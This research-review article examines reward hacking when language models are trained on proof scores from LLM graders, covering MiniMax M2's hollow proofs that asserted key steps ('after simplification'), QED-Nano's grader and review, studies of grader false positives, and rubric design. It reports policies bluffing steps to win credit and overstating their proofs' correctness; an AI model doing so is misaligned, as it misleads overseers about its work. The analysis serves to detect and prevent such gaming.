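One proof concerns a problem from the 2010 International Mathematical Olympiad. Six boxes in a row each hold one coin. One move takes a coin from any of the first five boxes and adds two coins to the next box. The other takes a coin from any of the first four boxes and swaps the contents of the next two. The question is whether these moves can leave exactly 2010^(2010^2010) coins in the last box and none in the others.

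In its proof, the policy defines a weighted count of the coins and asserts that the moves can change it by any whole number. It then checks a few remainders, finds no obstacle and answers yes. This does not prove that a suitable sequence of moves exists, so the second grader was right to reject the argument.

However, the second grader also said the correct answer was no. It claimed that the sum of the coins, weighted 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 from the first box to the last, always has the same remainder when divided by 2011. This is false, because the sum starts at 63, and taking one coin from the first box and adding two to the second raises it to 66, which changes the remainder.

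The correct answer is yes. If the next two boxes are empty, the moves can turn *a* coins in one box into 2^*a* coins in the next. Repeating this a few times produces more coins than the target. The second kind of move can then remove the surplus one coin at a time, because swapping two empty boxes changes nothing else.

Something similar happened with a proof for a 2010 Russian competition problem. The problem calls a positive whole number n unlucky if it cannot be written as (x² − 1)/(y² − 1) with whole numbers x and y greater than 1. The policy claimed that every odd square from 9 upwards is unlucky. At the critical step, it wrote that substituting and simplifying "leads to contradictions", but it did not derive one.

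The second grader offered 9 = (5² − 1)/(2² − 1) as a counterexample to the policy's claim, but the right-hand side is 24/3 = 8, and 9 is unlucky. The claim is still false, because 225 is an odd square and equals (26² − 1)/(2² − 1). The policy's final answer, that there are infinitely many unlucky numbers, is true, since the square of every odd prime is unlucky. Chen and colleagues repeat the second grader's error in their discussion, as they do with the coin problem.

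The third example should not have been in the training data. The problem is to determine whether copies of a certain tile can cover a floor evenly, but the tile's shape appears only in a figure that the policy never received. The policy assumed a 2 × 2 square and dismissed the other shapes by writing that it had checked them. No honest attempt could have solved the problem as given, so only a guess could earn full marks.

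The fourth proof is about a game in which one player removes points from the edge of a grid while the other moves a token towards the edge. The policy wrote an argument that the first player can always block the token, then contradicted it by answering "No" when asked whether that player has a winning strategy.

These cases show that the M2 grader gave full marks to hollow proofs. The audit's percentages are less certain because they depend on a second grader, which made false mathematical claims in at least two of the four printed verdicts. Both times it still found a real gap in the proof, so its errors may have affected its explanations more than its scores. A human check of all 30 proofs would settle this.

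### QED-Nano's training and its grader

Chen and colleagues conclude that a long run with a single grader and marking scheme will, "with high probability", end in reward hacking instead of real gains. That is a broad conclusion to draw from the M2 run. QED-Nano partly tests it, because Qu and colleagues also used one grader with one marking scheme per problem.

They first trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, a model with 685 billion parameters. They compared training on 7,500 proofs that had not been filtered for correctness with training on 4,300 correct solutions to different problems. The smaller set gave better results, and they started reinforcement learning from a model trained on it.

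The reinforcement learning used a method called Reasoning Cache. The policy reasons for a while, another model summarises its progress, and the policy continues from the problem and the summary. This lets the policy work on a problem for longer without training on one very long text.

Qu and colleagues ran two tests to choose the training grader, both based on a proof's score relative to the average for its problem. The first compared five sets of grading instructions for GPT-OSS-20B on 438 human-marked solutions to 22 competition problems. The best set was a strict version of Ma and colleagues' prompt, which penalises a proof for leaving out a step in the marking scheme. Its average error was 1.21 points out of 7, compared with 1.43 for the ordinary version. The worst set, with an average error of 1.57, included an explicit warning that language models often bluff.

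A second test used 60 problems from the training set and treated marks by Gemini 3 Pro as correct. GPT-OSS-20B had an average error of 1.19 points, and GPT-OSS-120B was only slightly better at 1.16. The team therefore used the smaller model, without a reference solution because including one had raised its error to 1.26.

Neither test measured how often the grader accepts a hollow proof. An average error of more than one point is also large enough to matter, because group-relative training can turn a one-point difference into a strong signal. The proofs came from models that had never trained against this grader, and a policy that learns from its scores may produce errors that were rare in the test.

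### What QED-Nano's results suggest

Qu and colleagues evaluated the model on two sets of proof problems and one set of problems with known answers. Gemini 3 Pro graded the proofs. The table gives percentage scores, without any extra procedure for combining several attempts.

| Stage | ProofBench | IMO-ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 19.5 | 20.4 | 55.8 |
| After imitating DeepSeekMath-V2 | 33.3 | 39.5 | 57.5 |
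| After reinforcement learning | 44.9 | 40.0 | 67.5 |

Reinforcement learning raised the ProofBench score by 11.6 points. The grader for this test was not the one used in training, so the policy learned more than how to get high marks from GPT-OSS-20B. But ProofBench's marking schemes have the same three-part form as the training schemes, and the grading instructions used in training were adapted from ProofBench's. Gemini 3 Pro had also written the training schemes. A habit that earns undeserved credit in training could therefore earn it on ProofBench too.

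On IMO-ProofBench, which has its own grading instructions, the score rose by only 0.5 points. The reported spread for the earlier model was 2.9 points, so this is not a measurable gain. The policy may have learned to satisfy a particular style of marking scheme, or imitation may have already taught it most of what helps on these problems. When the team applied reinforcement learning directly to the original model, scores on both proof benchmarks rose.

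The 10-point gain on IMO-AnswerBench is better evidence of a real improvement. The problems have checkable answers, so persuasive writing does not raise the score, and the team did not train on answer-only questions.

However, part of the gain may have come simply from the model finishing more of its attempts. The imitation stage left it prone to rambling, sometimes for hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words). Early in reinforcement learning, often about 60% of its attempts ran past the length limit. Training shortened its outputs, which would lead to more correct answers even if its reasoning were no better. A correct answer also does not show that the argument for it is complete.

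### The manual review of QED-Nano

Qu and colleagues also checked for reward hacking by hand. An experienced evaluator from the team reviewed proofs for 14 problems and compared the marks with Gemini 3 Pro's. They report that the evaluator and Gemini agreed on most problems, that Gemini occasionally gave slightly higher marks, and that there was "no clear evidence of reward hacking against the Gemini 3 Pro grader".

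That finding concerns Gemini 3 Pro, but the policy trained on scores from GPT-OSS-20B and could have learned to exploit weaknesses that Gemini doesn't share. Gemini would then give the proofs low marks, the human would agree, and the review would not reveal the exploit. The evaluator gave QED-Nano 0 or 1 point on nine of the 14 problems. If GPT-OSS-20B had given those nine proofs high marks, the result would resemble MiniMax's audit, but the review does not include GPT-OSS-20B's scores.

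The individual comments are also less reassuring than the summary. For six of the 14 problems, the evaluator thought Gemini 3 Pro or the marking scheme gave QED-Nano too many points. Gemini gave 6 points to one proof that missed some of the solutions, while the evaluator gave it 4. In a grid-tiling problem, the marking scheme gave a point for restating the question in terms of permutations, which the evaluator considered too trivial to deserve one.

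The largest disagreement was over a geometry problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proof came from QED-Nano running inside a program that has the model write, check and revise many attempts. Gemini 3 Pro gave the proof 7 points, and the evaluator gave it 0 because it contained algebraic errors and skipped major calculations. At one point, QED-Nano wrote that a "straightforward (though lengthy) algebraic simplification" gave the required result. This closely resembles the phrase "after simplification" that MiniMax found in the M2 proofs.

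Qu and colleagues do not regard this proof as deliberate reward hacking, since other models often tried similar approaches to the same problem. That is a reasonable argument that the habit may not have come from this training run. But reward hacking does not require intent, only that training made such skipped steps more common, and a review of finished proofs can't establish this without a matching sample from before the reinforcement learning.

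The evaluator marked the original Qwen model on five of the problems and gave it 10 points out of 35. QED-Nano got 12 on the same five. It did much better on two of them but scored seven points lower on another. On that problem, the original model had written a complete proof, while QED-Nano got stuck repeating an equation. Five problems are too few to establish a trend, and the comparison includes the effect of imitation as well as reinforcement learning.

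The human review was also not fully independent of the automated grader. The evaluator gave one long geometry proof 7 points and wrote that, given its complexity, they would trust the automated grader's judgement that it was correct. Human reviewers can therefore also fail to check long calculations, at least when they have limited time.

### Two runs with different rewards

Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, describe a third way to reward proofs. They trained SU-01, a 30-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning, first on problems whose answers a program or another model could check, and then on the quality of whole proofs. In the second stage, DeepSeekMath-V2 graded each complete solution as either 0 or 1. Binary grading removes partial credit, but a hollow proof still earns full marks if the grader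 accepts it.

Li and colleagues warn that this reward is more vulnerable to "judge artifacts" than a check of the final answer. Before grading, their software checks for stray formatting markers, badly separated reasoning and severe repetition. It replaces any affected text with a safe fallback answer, so the policy can't gain from confusing the grader in these ways. A fluent proof without a real argument has none of these faults, so it would reach the grader unchanged.

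They also save rare successful proofs of hard problems and train on them again, which keeps a valuable example from being lost after one update. But if the grader accepted an incorrect proof, this could reinforce the mistake several times. Accepted proofs are more likely to be false positives on problems that the policy almost never solves, as in the earlier calculation where only 29% of accepted proofs were correct.

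Shao and colleagues reported a related problem while training DeepSeekMath-V2. They rewarded a policy with scores from a separate grader, then asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response. The policy tended to claim its proof was correct even when the grader disagreed. This is overconfidence about the proof, and it does not show that the policy was fooling the grader, which had noticed the errors. The team then made the accuracy of the self-assessment part of the reward.

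### What could explain the difference between M2 and QED-Nano

The simplest explanation is that MiniMax ran a check that could reveal the problem, comparing the training grader's scores with another grader's at different points in the run. The published QED-Nano review compares a human's marks with those of Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the marking schemes for training but did not score the policy's proofs during training. GPT-OSS-20B scored them, and the policy could have hacked it without this appearing in the results.

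If QED-Nano did avoid hacking, its grading instructions may have helped. They required GPT-OSS-20B to penalise missing steps and give credit only for justified claims, whereas keywords could apparently be enough to earn credit from the M2 grader. The instructions did better than the alternatives in a test on existing proofs, but nobody has published a pair of training runs that differ only in their grading instructions.

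The choice of problems may also have mattered. Qu and colleagues removed problems with images, which would have excluded the floor-tiling question from the M2 data. They also used a language model to screen out incomplete problems and flawed reference solutions, and dropped problems that the original model never solved. Bluffing raises scores most on problems the policy cannot solve, so these filters would have left fewer chances to gain from it.

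The imitation stage could have had a similar effect. A policy that has learned from thousands of correct proofs is more likely to complete a hard step, so it has less to gain from asserting the step without proof. Alternatively, a small model may be worse at finding a grader's weaknesses, in which case the same reward might fail with a more capable policy.

Training length may also matter. Chen and colleagues describe reward hacking as a slow shift in the policy's output, and their audit covers steps 200 to 250. SU-01 had only 200 steps of reinforcement learning, including the stage that rewarded correct answers. The amount of data per step can vary widely between runs, so these numbers are not directly comparable, but a short run gives the policy fewer chances to learn the grader's weaknesses.

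MiniMax changed several of these things at once for its next model, M3, including the number of graders and how it combined their scores, so researchers cannot use its later results to isolate any one cause. QED-Nano is better suited to a test because Qu and colleagues released the models from before and after reinforcement learning, along with the training data and code. Other researchers could generate proofs with both models, score them with the training grader, GPT-OSS-20B, and have experts mark the same proofs. If the grader overrated the later model's proofs more than the earlier one's, that would be evidence of hacking that the original review could not have found.

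## How often do graders give high marks to wrong proofs, and what misleads them?

In tests published in 2025 and 2026, error rates varied widely with the grader, its instructions and the proofs. On one set of university-level proofs, the most lenient grader passed about three quarters of the proofs that experts had failed. The grader that best matched the experts still passed more than a third of those failed proofs. None of these proofs came from a policy trained against the grader, so the tests show how often graders err before a policy learns to exploit their weaknesses.

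### Seven graders against 48 experts

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with human experts on 272 advanced undergraduate and early graduate problems in ten fields, from differential equations to graph theory. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 people with doctoral-level training spent over 1,000 hours marking them. Where possible, two experts marked each problem independently and a third settled disagreements.

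Experts and graders gave each proof a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. A score of 0.9 allows a small oversight in the explanation, while 0.75 means a small mathematical mistake. Gonzalez and colleagues count 0.9 or more as a pass.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of those the experts had failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro came closest to the experts across the widest range of fields, but it passed 38.0% of the failed proofs. Not all of these proofs were badly wrong. A proof that an expert gave 0.75 for one small mistake counts as a false positive if the grader gave it 0.9.

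A grader can misjudge many proofs and still have an overall pass rate close to the experts'. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, closer to the experts' 67.7% than any other grader. But it passed 39.6% of the proofs the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. That is about 128 false positives and 83 false negatives per 1,000 proofs. These errors largely cancel in the overall pass rate but not in training, where each one rewards or penalises a particular proof.

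The graders also marked every proof under a stricter scheme, which penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them. The table compares their verdicts with the experts'.

| Grader | Same verdict as experts | Failed proofs it passed | Passed proofs it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 81.6% | 34.4% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.9% | 35.1% | 16.1% |
| Grok 4 | 80.6% | 39.4% | 10.1% |
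| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.7% | 41.1% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.5% | 41.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 76.9% | 59.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.9% | 72.1% | 3.4% |

Overall agreement with the experts differs by only seven percentage points between the best and worst graders, but the false-positive rate more than doubles. Most of the proofs were good, so a grader that passed every proof would agree with the experts 67.7% of the time.

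Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that graders largely ignore changes to the marking scheme. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts' marks, for example, was 0.69 under the ordinary scheme and 0.67 under the stricter one. But the experts marked only under the ordinary scheme, so a grader that followed the stricter one perfectly would have given marks further from theirs. The comparison therefore can't show whether better instructions would make graders more accurate.

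The newest graders in this test are GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Developers have since released stronger models, which may make fewer mistakes. But training often uses smaller, faster graders, such as GPT-OSS-20B, which scored QED-Nano's proofs, so results for weaker models are still relevant.

### The two versions of the study

The February 2026 preprint emphasises score inflation by graders, which reached 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick, but only in combinatorics. Over all ten fields, Llama gave an average score of 0.901 and the experts gave 0.795, a difference of 0.106. For GPT-5.2 Pro, the difference was 0.035. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs 0.14 and 0.15 lower than the experts did.

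General grade inflation matters less in group-relative training than it appears from these figures, because an equal increase in the marks for every proof of a problem cancels out. False positives, where a wrong proof gets high marks, matter more.

The later version, for the International Conference on Machine Learning, emphasizes them more. In its abstract, Gonzalez and colleagues lead with Llama's 74.8% rate and report that some graders give higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical notation. They also added analyses in response to reviewers who had suggested simpler explanations for the errors.

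Gonzalez and colleagues found little sign that graders favour proofs by models from their own family. After adjusting for the experts' scores and each grader's general strictness, the largest such effect was 0.033 on the 0 to 1 scale, for Gemini, and the effects for Claude, GPT and DeepSeek were slightly negative. The lenient graders still accepted many failed proofs when they had to answer only pass or fail, so their leniency probably did not come from confusion over the six-level scale.

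The researchers also checked whether solutions were available online. The models that wrote the proofs did about equally well on problems with and without online solutions, averaging 0.826 and 0.809. This suggests the models were not simply reciting solutions, but we can infer little about the graders from it.

Asking graders for a score before a justification could still have affected the results. The main test required the score alone first, so a model that does no hidden reasoning would have graded a whole proof without working through it in writing. QED-Nano's training grader, by contrast, returned a written assessment and a list of errors with its score. Gonzalez and colleagues also examined runs in which graders could write a critique, and say the critiques often identified serious flaws even though the score was generous. They give no error rate for those runs, so the effect of letting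 Llama write out its reasoning first is unknown.

### Partial credit for almost nothing

Pass rates don't capture undeserved scores below the pass mark, which matter when training uses partial credit. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 restated the theorem, said it would prove both directions separately and stopped mid-word. Five graders gave this fragment between 0.5 and 0.75, although it contained no proof. Because these scores are below the pass mark, they don't add to the false-positive rate.

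Some submissions contained only the problem and an error message from the software that generated the proofs. The experts gave them 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro repeatedly gave them 0.25 or 0.5. In one justification, it wrote that there was no mathematical argument and that the credit was for including the problem and its formatting.

Such scores could distort training on hard problems. If three serious but flawed attempts receive 0.25 each and an empty one receives 0.5, the empty one gets an advantage of +1.73.

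### What a marking scheme adds

The university-level test gave every grader a marking scheme. Ma and colleagues measured how much a marking scheme and a reference solution help by testing six models in 2025, with and without them, on their 435 olympiad and undergraduate competition proofs. The table gives the average difference between the models' scores and the experts', in points out of 7.

| Grader | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
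|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme reduced every grader's error more than the reference solution did. Without either document, all six graders gave scores that were too high on average, from 0.92 points too high for o3 to 2.61 for GPT-4o.

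This overscoring mainly affected weak proofs. For proofs worth 0 to 2 points, o3's scores without either document averaged 1.7 points too high. For proofs worth 5 to 7 points, its scores averaged 0.8 points higher with both documents than without them. Leaving the documents out therefore narrows the score gap between bad and good proofs that group-relative training depends on.

The best configuration used o3 with both documents, instructions that allowed alternative methods, and the median of five runs. Its average error was 0.93 points, compared with 0.98 for a typical single run, but about 22% of its scores were still more than one point away from the experts' scores.

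More rigid instructions helped some weaker graders. Telling Gemini-2.5-Pro to follow the scheme literally and penalise any departure reduced its average error from 1.34 to 1.23 points, but the same instructions raised o3's from 0.96 to 1.10. Having the model identify errors first and assign a score in a second pass helped o4-mini but made o3 worse.

These results may be better than a developer could expect in practice, because the experts and graders used the same marking schemes. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 newly generated schemes, its accuracy fell, even when the new schemes came from the same model and instructions as the originals.

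### Stricter instructions, larger graders and repeated grading

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tested pass/fail graders on 204 proofs from 2025 competitions. It compared three prompts: a general one that asks the grader to review each step, and two written specifically for proofs. The moderate proof prompt passes a proof that would earn at least 5 of 7 points, while the strict one requires a rigorous justification for every step. Each verdict was the majority result of five runs.

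| Grader | Instructions | Share of accepted proofs that were correct | Share of correct proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | General | 18% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | Moderate | 23% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | Strict | 58% | 87% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | General | 42% | 95% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Moderate | 46% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Strict | 94% | 45% |

With the moderate instructions, replacing Qwen3-30B with the larger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader doubled the share of accepted proofs that were correct. The strict instructions made the larger grader's acceptances much more reliable, but it rejected more than half of the correct proofs. If its grades were used as a training reward, they would rarely reinforce wrong proofs but would often penalise correct ones.

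Having the grader judge each step separately, and accepting a proof only if every step passed, had a similar effect. When GPT-OSS-120B graded Ma and colleagues' proofs this way, 89% of the proofs it accepted were correct, up from 74%. But it accepted only 36% of the correct proofs, down from 79%.

The 74% figure also depends heavily on the test set. With the same moderate instructions, the same grader reached only 46% on the 2025 competition proofs, where correct proofs were rarer. On Ma and colleagues' set, its verdicts agreed with the human labels 89% of the time, yet about a quarter of the proofs it accepted were wrong.

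Mahdavi and colleagues found that grading each proof repeatedly improved the choice of the best proof from several, with the improvement levelling off at about 32 judgements per proof. Repetition averages out random errors, but it can't correct a mistake that the grader makes nearly every time.

### Whether graders check the argument

A grader can do well on a test without following the mathematics. On a public set of 292 proofs with human labels, Mahdavi and colleagues tried a rule based only on whether the problem contained the word "triangle" and whether the proof contained a row of dashes. The rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. A small neural network trained on numerical summaries of the problem and proof reached 75%, compared with 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.

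The rule worked because of how the data had been collected. Language models often wrote incorrect geometry proofs, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than other models, used dashes to separate sections. A respectable score on this test is therefore weak evidence of mathematical understanding, although the rule's success does not prove that GPT-4.1 or any other grader relied on these clues.

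To test whether a grader could detect mathematical errors, the researchers also used 19 hard problems with numerical answers. For each problem, they collected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers, so recognising the type of problem or the model that wrote the solution would not help the grader. They then trained Qwen3-30B to grade proofs, using human labels as the reward.

With the moderate instructions, training raised the share of accepted competition proofs that were correct from 23% to 54%. On the numerical problems, the share of accepted solutions with right answers rose only from 60% to 63%, which is within the normal variation between runs. The trained grader also accepted far fewer solutions of both kinds, and its acceptance rate for those with right answers fell from 67% to 17%.

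Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the grader had mainly learned to be stricter and to recognise features of bad proofs, such as missing justifications. This is plausible but not certain, because a solution can have the right answer and a poor argument, so some of the extra rejections may have been correct. Recognising missing justifications would also help the grader reject hollow proofs, even if it had not become better at checking calculations.

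### What misleads a grader

Graders sometimes fail to notice that a critical step is missing or wrong. In one of Gonzalez and colleagues' examples, a proof had to show that a certain map leaves every rational number unchanged, but it assumed this fact instead. An expert gave the proof 0.5, but all seven graders missed the circularity, and several gave it full marks. The fact is true and easy to prove, since the map sends 1 to 1 and therefore also fixes the whole numbers and their ratios. A grader that knows this may supply the missing reasoning itself.

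In another proof, the main step was a false bound on the number of connected sets in a graph. The formula, d(d − 1)^(L − 1), counts walks that never immediately turn back, but connected sets can also branch. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave the proof 0.75, and GPT-5.2 Pro gave it 0.5. All three criticised it only for being unfinished.

Noticing an error does not guarantee a low score. GPT-5.2 Pro correctly explained why one proposed function could not have the required property, then gave the proof 0.5. Similarly, Ma and colleagues inspected 50 of their grader's large grading errors and found that it often treated a fatal logical mistake as a minor gap in justification. Neither study measures how often graders accept a proof whose only fault is a missing critical step (the probability q in the earlier two-squares theorem example), so q remains unknown for these graders.

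Gonzalez and colleagues argue that graders reward an authoritative tone and a plausible set-up, but they did not test the effect of tone separately. Such a test would require giving a grader the same argument in confident and cautious language, and none of these three studies reports one.

There is indirect evidence that graders overrate some kinds of writing. Ma and colleagues found that overrated proofs often copied the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods even though their central claims were false. Grading errors also varied with the model that wrote the proof. With both documents, their o3 grader scored Gemini-2.5-Pro's proofs 0.31 points too high and o3's own proofs 0.37 points too low. The Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 graders also overrated Gemini's proofs more than o3's. The proofs' style could explain this, but so could differences in their quality or in the kinds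 of mistakes they contain.

Gonzalez and colleagues measured the correlation between graders' scores and the density of LaTeX, the code used to typeset mathematics. It was 0.169 for Qwen 2.5 Max, 0.157 for Llama 4 Maverick and −0.036 for GPT-5.2 Pro. The first two are statistically significant but small, with notation density accounting for less than 3% of the variation in scores. Those correlations might arise because good proofs contain more notation, though GPT-5.2 Pro's result makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. The researchers say they also examined proof length but don't give a correlation for it.

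In Ma and colleagues' experiment, all six graders gave higher average scores, by 0.31 to 0.82 points, when they had the reference solution as well as the marking scheme. This corrected o3, which had been too harsh, but made most of the others too generous, or more so if they already were. The graders may have relied too much on the reference solution and used it to fill gaps in the proofs, though the experiment did not test this. The effect on training could be small, since agreement with the experts on how to rank each problem's proofs improved for three graders and worsened for the other three.

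### Why a low error rate does not make a reward safe

Suppose a grader gives full marks to only 2% of wrong proofs, much less often than any grader in the university-level test. If a policy writes 16 wrong proofs for a hard problem and the grader's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.98^16 = 0.28

In a batch of 64 such problems, about 18 would have a false positive among their 16 proofs. If the other 15 proofs for one of those problems score 0, training reinforces the false positive as strongly as it would a correct proof.

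Mahdavi and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade 48 proofs for two hard problems from the 2025 USA olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted 7 of them, so its verdicts were right 85% of the time. Neither giving it a reference solution nor taking a majority vote over five judgements stopped it from accepting wrong proofs.

In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent. They can depend on a feature that some proofs have and others lack.

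Suppose 1% of a policy's wrong proofs have such a feature, and the grader accepts half of those and 1.5% of the other wrong proofs. Its overall false-positive rate is then about 2%. In a test with 435 wrong proofs, only about four would have the feature and about two of those would pass, too few for anyone to notice a pattern.

If training then spreads the feature to 60% of the policy's wrong proofs, the false-positive rate becomes

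0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.015 = 0.306

or about 31%. The grader has not changed, and repeating the original test would still give about 2%. A change of this kind would fit MiniMax's run, where the policy drifted towards a style that its grader overrated.

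## Which marking schemes are hardest to exploit?

No published experiment appears to have trained the same proof-writing model under several marking schemes and compared how much it gamed them. Based on how the scoring rules award points, the hardest schemes to exploit should be those that require a written derivation at each checkpoint, cap the total if the critical step is missing, and deduct points for unsupported claims. Experiments on medical questions, science questions and short-answer mathematics support parts of this. Even a good scheme fails if the grader misapplies it, and a strict one can give low marks to valid proofs.

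### Grader errors and badly written criteria

A poor answer can score well because the grader credits it for a criterion it does not meet, or because it meets every criterion and the criteria don't cover its flaws. A more accurate grader does not fix the second problem, which comes from badly written criteria.

The hollow proof of the two-squares theorem could earn points through either a loosely worded checkpoint or a grader error. Suppose the checkpoint for the critical step reads "uses the pigeonhole principle to obtain a and b". The hollow proof names the principle and states that a and b exist, so a grader that awards the four points has applied the wording fairly. If the checkpoint instead requires the pairs, the count and the shared remainder, a grader that awards those points has made an error.

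*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured the two faults separately, using medical and science questions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own list of weighted criteria. In each run, a single grader, either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, supplied the reward by marking each criterion as met or not met. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers by the same criteria but played no part in training.

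Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions. The panel can also be wrong, but results were similar on a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians. There, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving.

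The researchers then used GPT-5.4 to describe what went wrong in 53,447 cases of undeserved credit. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a loosely related point. About one case in six closely resembles a hollow proof, because the answer makes the required claim but omits a supporting element, such as the reason for it. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was almost the same for both graders.

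These errors suggest that each checkpoint should contain a single claim. The critical step of the two-squares scheme requires numbers a and b such that a² + b² is positive, divisible by p and below 2p. A careless grader could award all four points to a proof that shows divisibility but omits the upper bound. If the bound had its own checkpoint, the grader would have to look for it.

The second fault remained even with the better grader. After the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the criteria, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

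The researchers suggest that the criteria put too much weight on what an answer should contain. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 8.6% rewarded true claims or the absence of unwanted content. They did not retrain the model with a different balance, so this explanation is untested.

Some of this damage matters less for proofs, since a correct proof remains correct even if it is too long. But proof schemes also mostly list things to include, so they can miss a false statement that the scheme's writer did not expect, and one false step can invalidate a whole proof. A scheme therefore needs to cap the score of any proof with a false or missing essential step, as well as deduct points for particular mistakes.

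### Six scoring rules applied to three proofs

The two-squares theorem can show how the scoring rules differ. Finding x is worth 2 points, the pigeonhole step 4 and the conclusion 1. The honest partial proof stops after finding x, while the hollow one asserts the pigeonhole step and draws the conclusion.

If the grader mistakes the assertion for a proof, the hollow proof gets 7 under every rule. The choice of rule can affect the score when the grader notices the gap or is unsure about it. Suppose an unsure grader gives the pigeonhole sentence one of its four points because it sounds plausible, and gives the conclusion one point because it follows from that sentence. These scores are illustrative.

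| Rule | Complete | Honest partial | Hollow, gap noticed | Hollow, grader unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points add up | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| No credit for only naming the pigeonhole principle | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| One point off for an unsupported claim | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total capped at 2 until the critical step is proved | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cap of 2, then one point off | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only 7, 6, 1 or 0 allowed | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 or 6 |

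Simple addition is the easiest rule to exploit, because the unsure grader gives the hollow proof twice as many points as the honest one. A zero-credit item removes the point for naming the principle but leaves the point for the conclusion. A deduction puts the hollow proof below the honest one when the grader notices the gap, but not when the grader is unsure.

The cap is more effective when the grader is unsure, because small amounts of undeserved credit no longer raise the total. But it does not penalise the bluff, which still raises the expected score if there is any chance the grader will accept the proof in full.

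If the cap is combined with a deduction, the hollow proof gets 1 point whether the grader notices the gap or is unsure. In a group with three honest partial proofs that score 2 each, the hollow proof's advantage is −1.73. Bluffing then raises the expected score only if the grader fully accepts more than one in six such gaps. Ma and colleagues' ProofBench schemes apply only the largest deduction, so they would need a small change to allow this combination.

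### How olympiad markers score incomplete proofs

The last row of the table uses the rating levels from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). Its IMO-ProofBench test has 60 problems and four main ratings: 7 for a correct proof, 6 for an almost correct one, 1 for partial progress and 0 otherwise. Human experts may give any whole number from 0 to 7, but the instructions for the automatic grader, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, allow only the four main ratings.

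The large gap between 1 and 6 resembles competition practice. Luong and colleagues explain that most olympiad solutions are either essentially correct and get 5 to 7 points, or leave the problem unsolved and get 0 to 2. In one of their examples, the problem was to find every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 tried only functions of the form ax + b and gave g(x) = 5x as the only solution. The answer is correct, but they say the argument would earn few or no points in a competition because it never rules out other kinds of function.

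The grader's instructions follow the same principle. A proof that makes an unjustified claim or leaves a major component unproved cannot get 6. The single point for partial progress generally goes only to results listed in the problem's own guidelines. The instructions also warn about solutions that "pretend" to be correct, but it is unclear how much this helps, since the least accurate grading instructions in Qu and colleagues' test for QED-Nano included a warning about bluffing.

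An uneven scale that skips from 1 point to 6 prevents an unsure grader from giving a hollow proof a few extra points. If the grader follows the instructions, the hollow proof gets 1 point, the same as an honest partial proof. If the grader mistakes the missing argument for a minor gap, the hollow proof gets 6. Grading errors become rarer but larger, which can be an improvement in group-relative training because a hollow proof that beats three tied proofs gets the same advantage whether it leads by one point or five.

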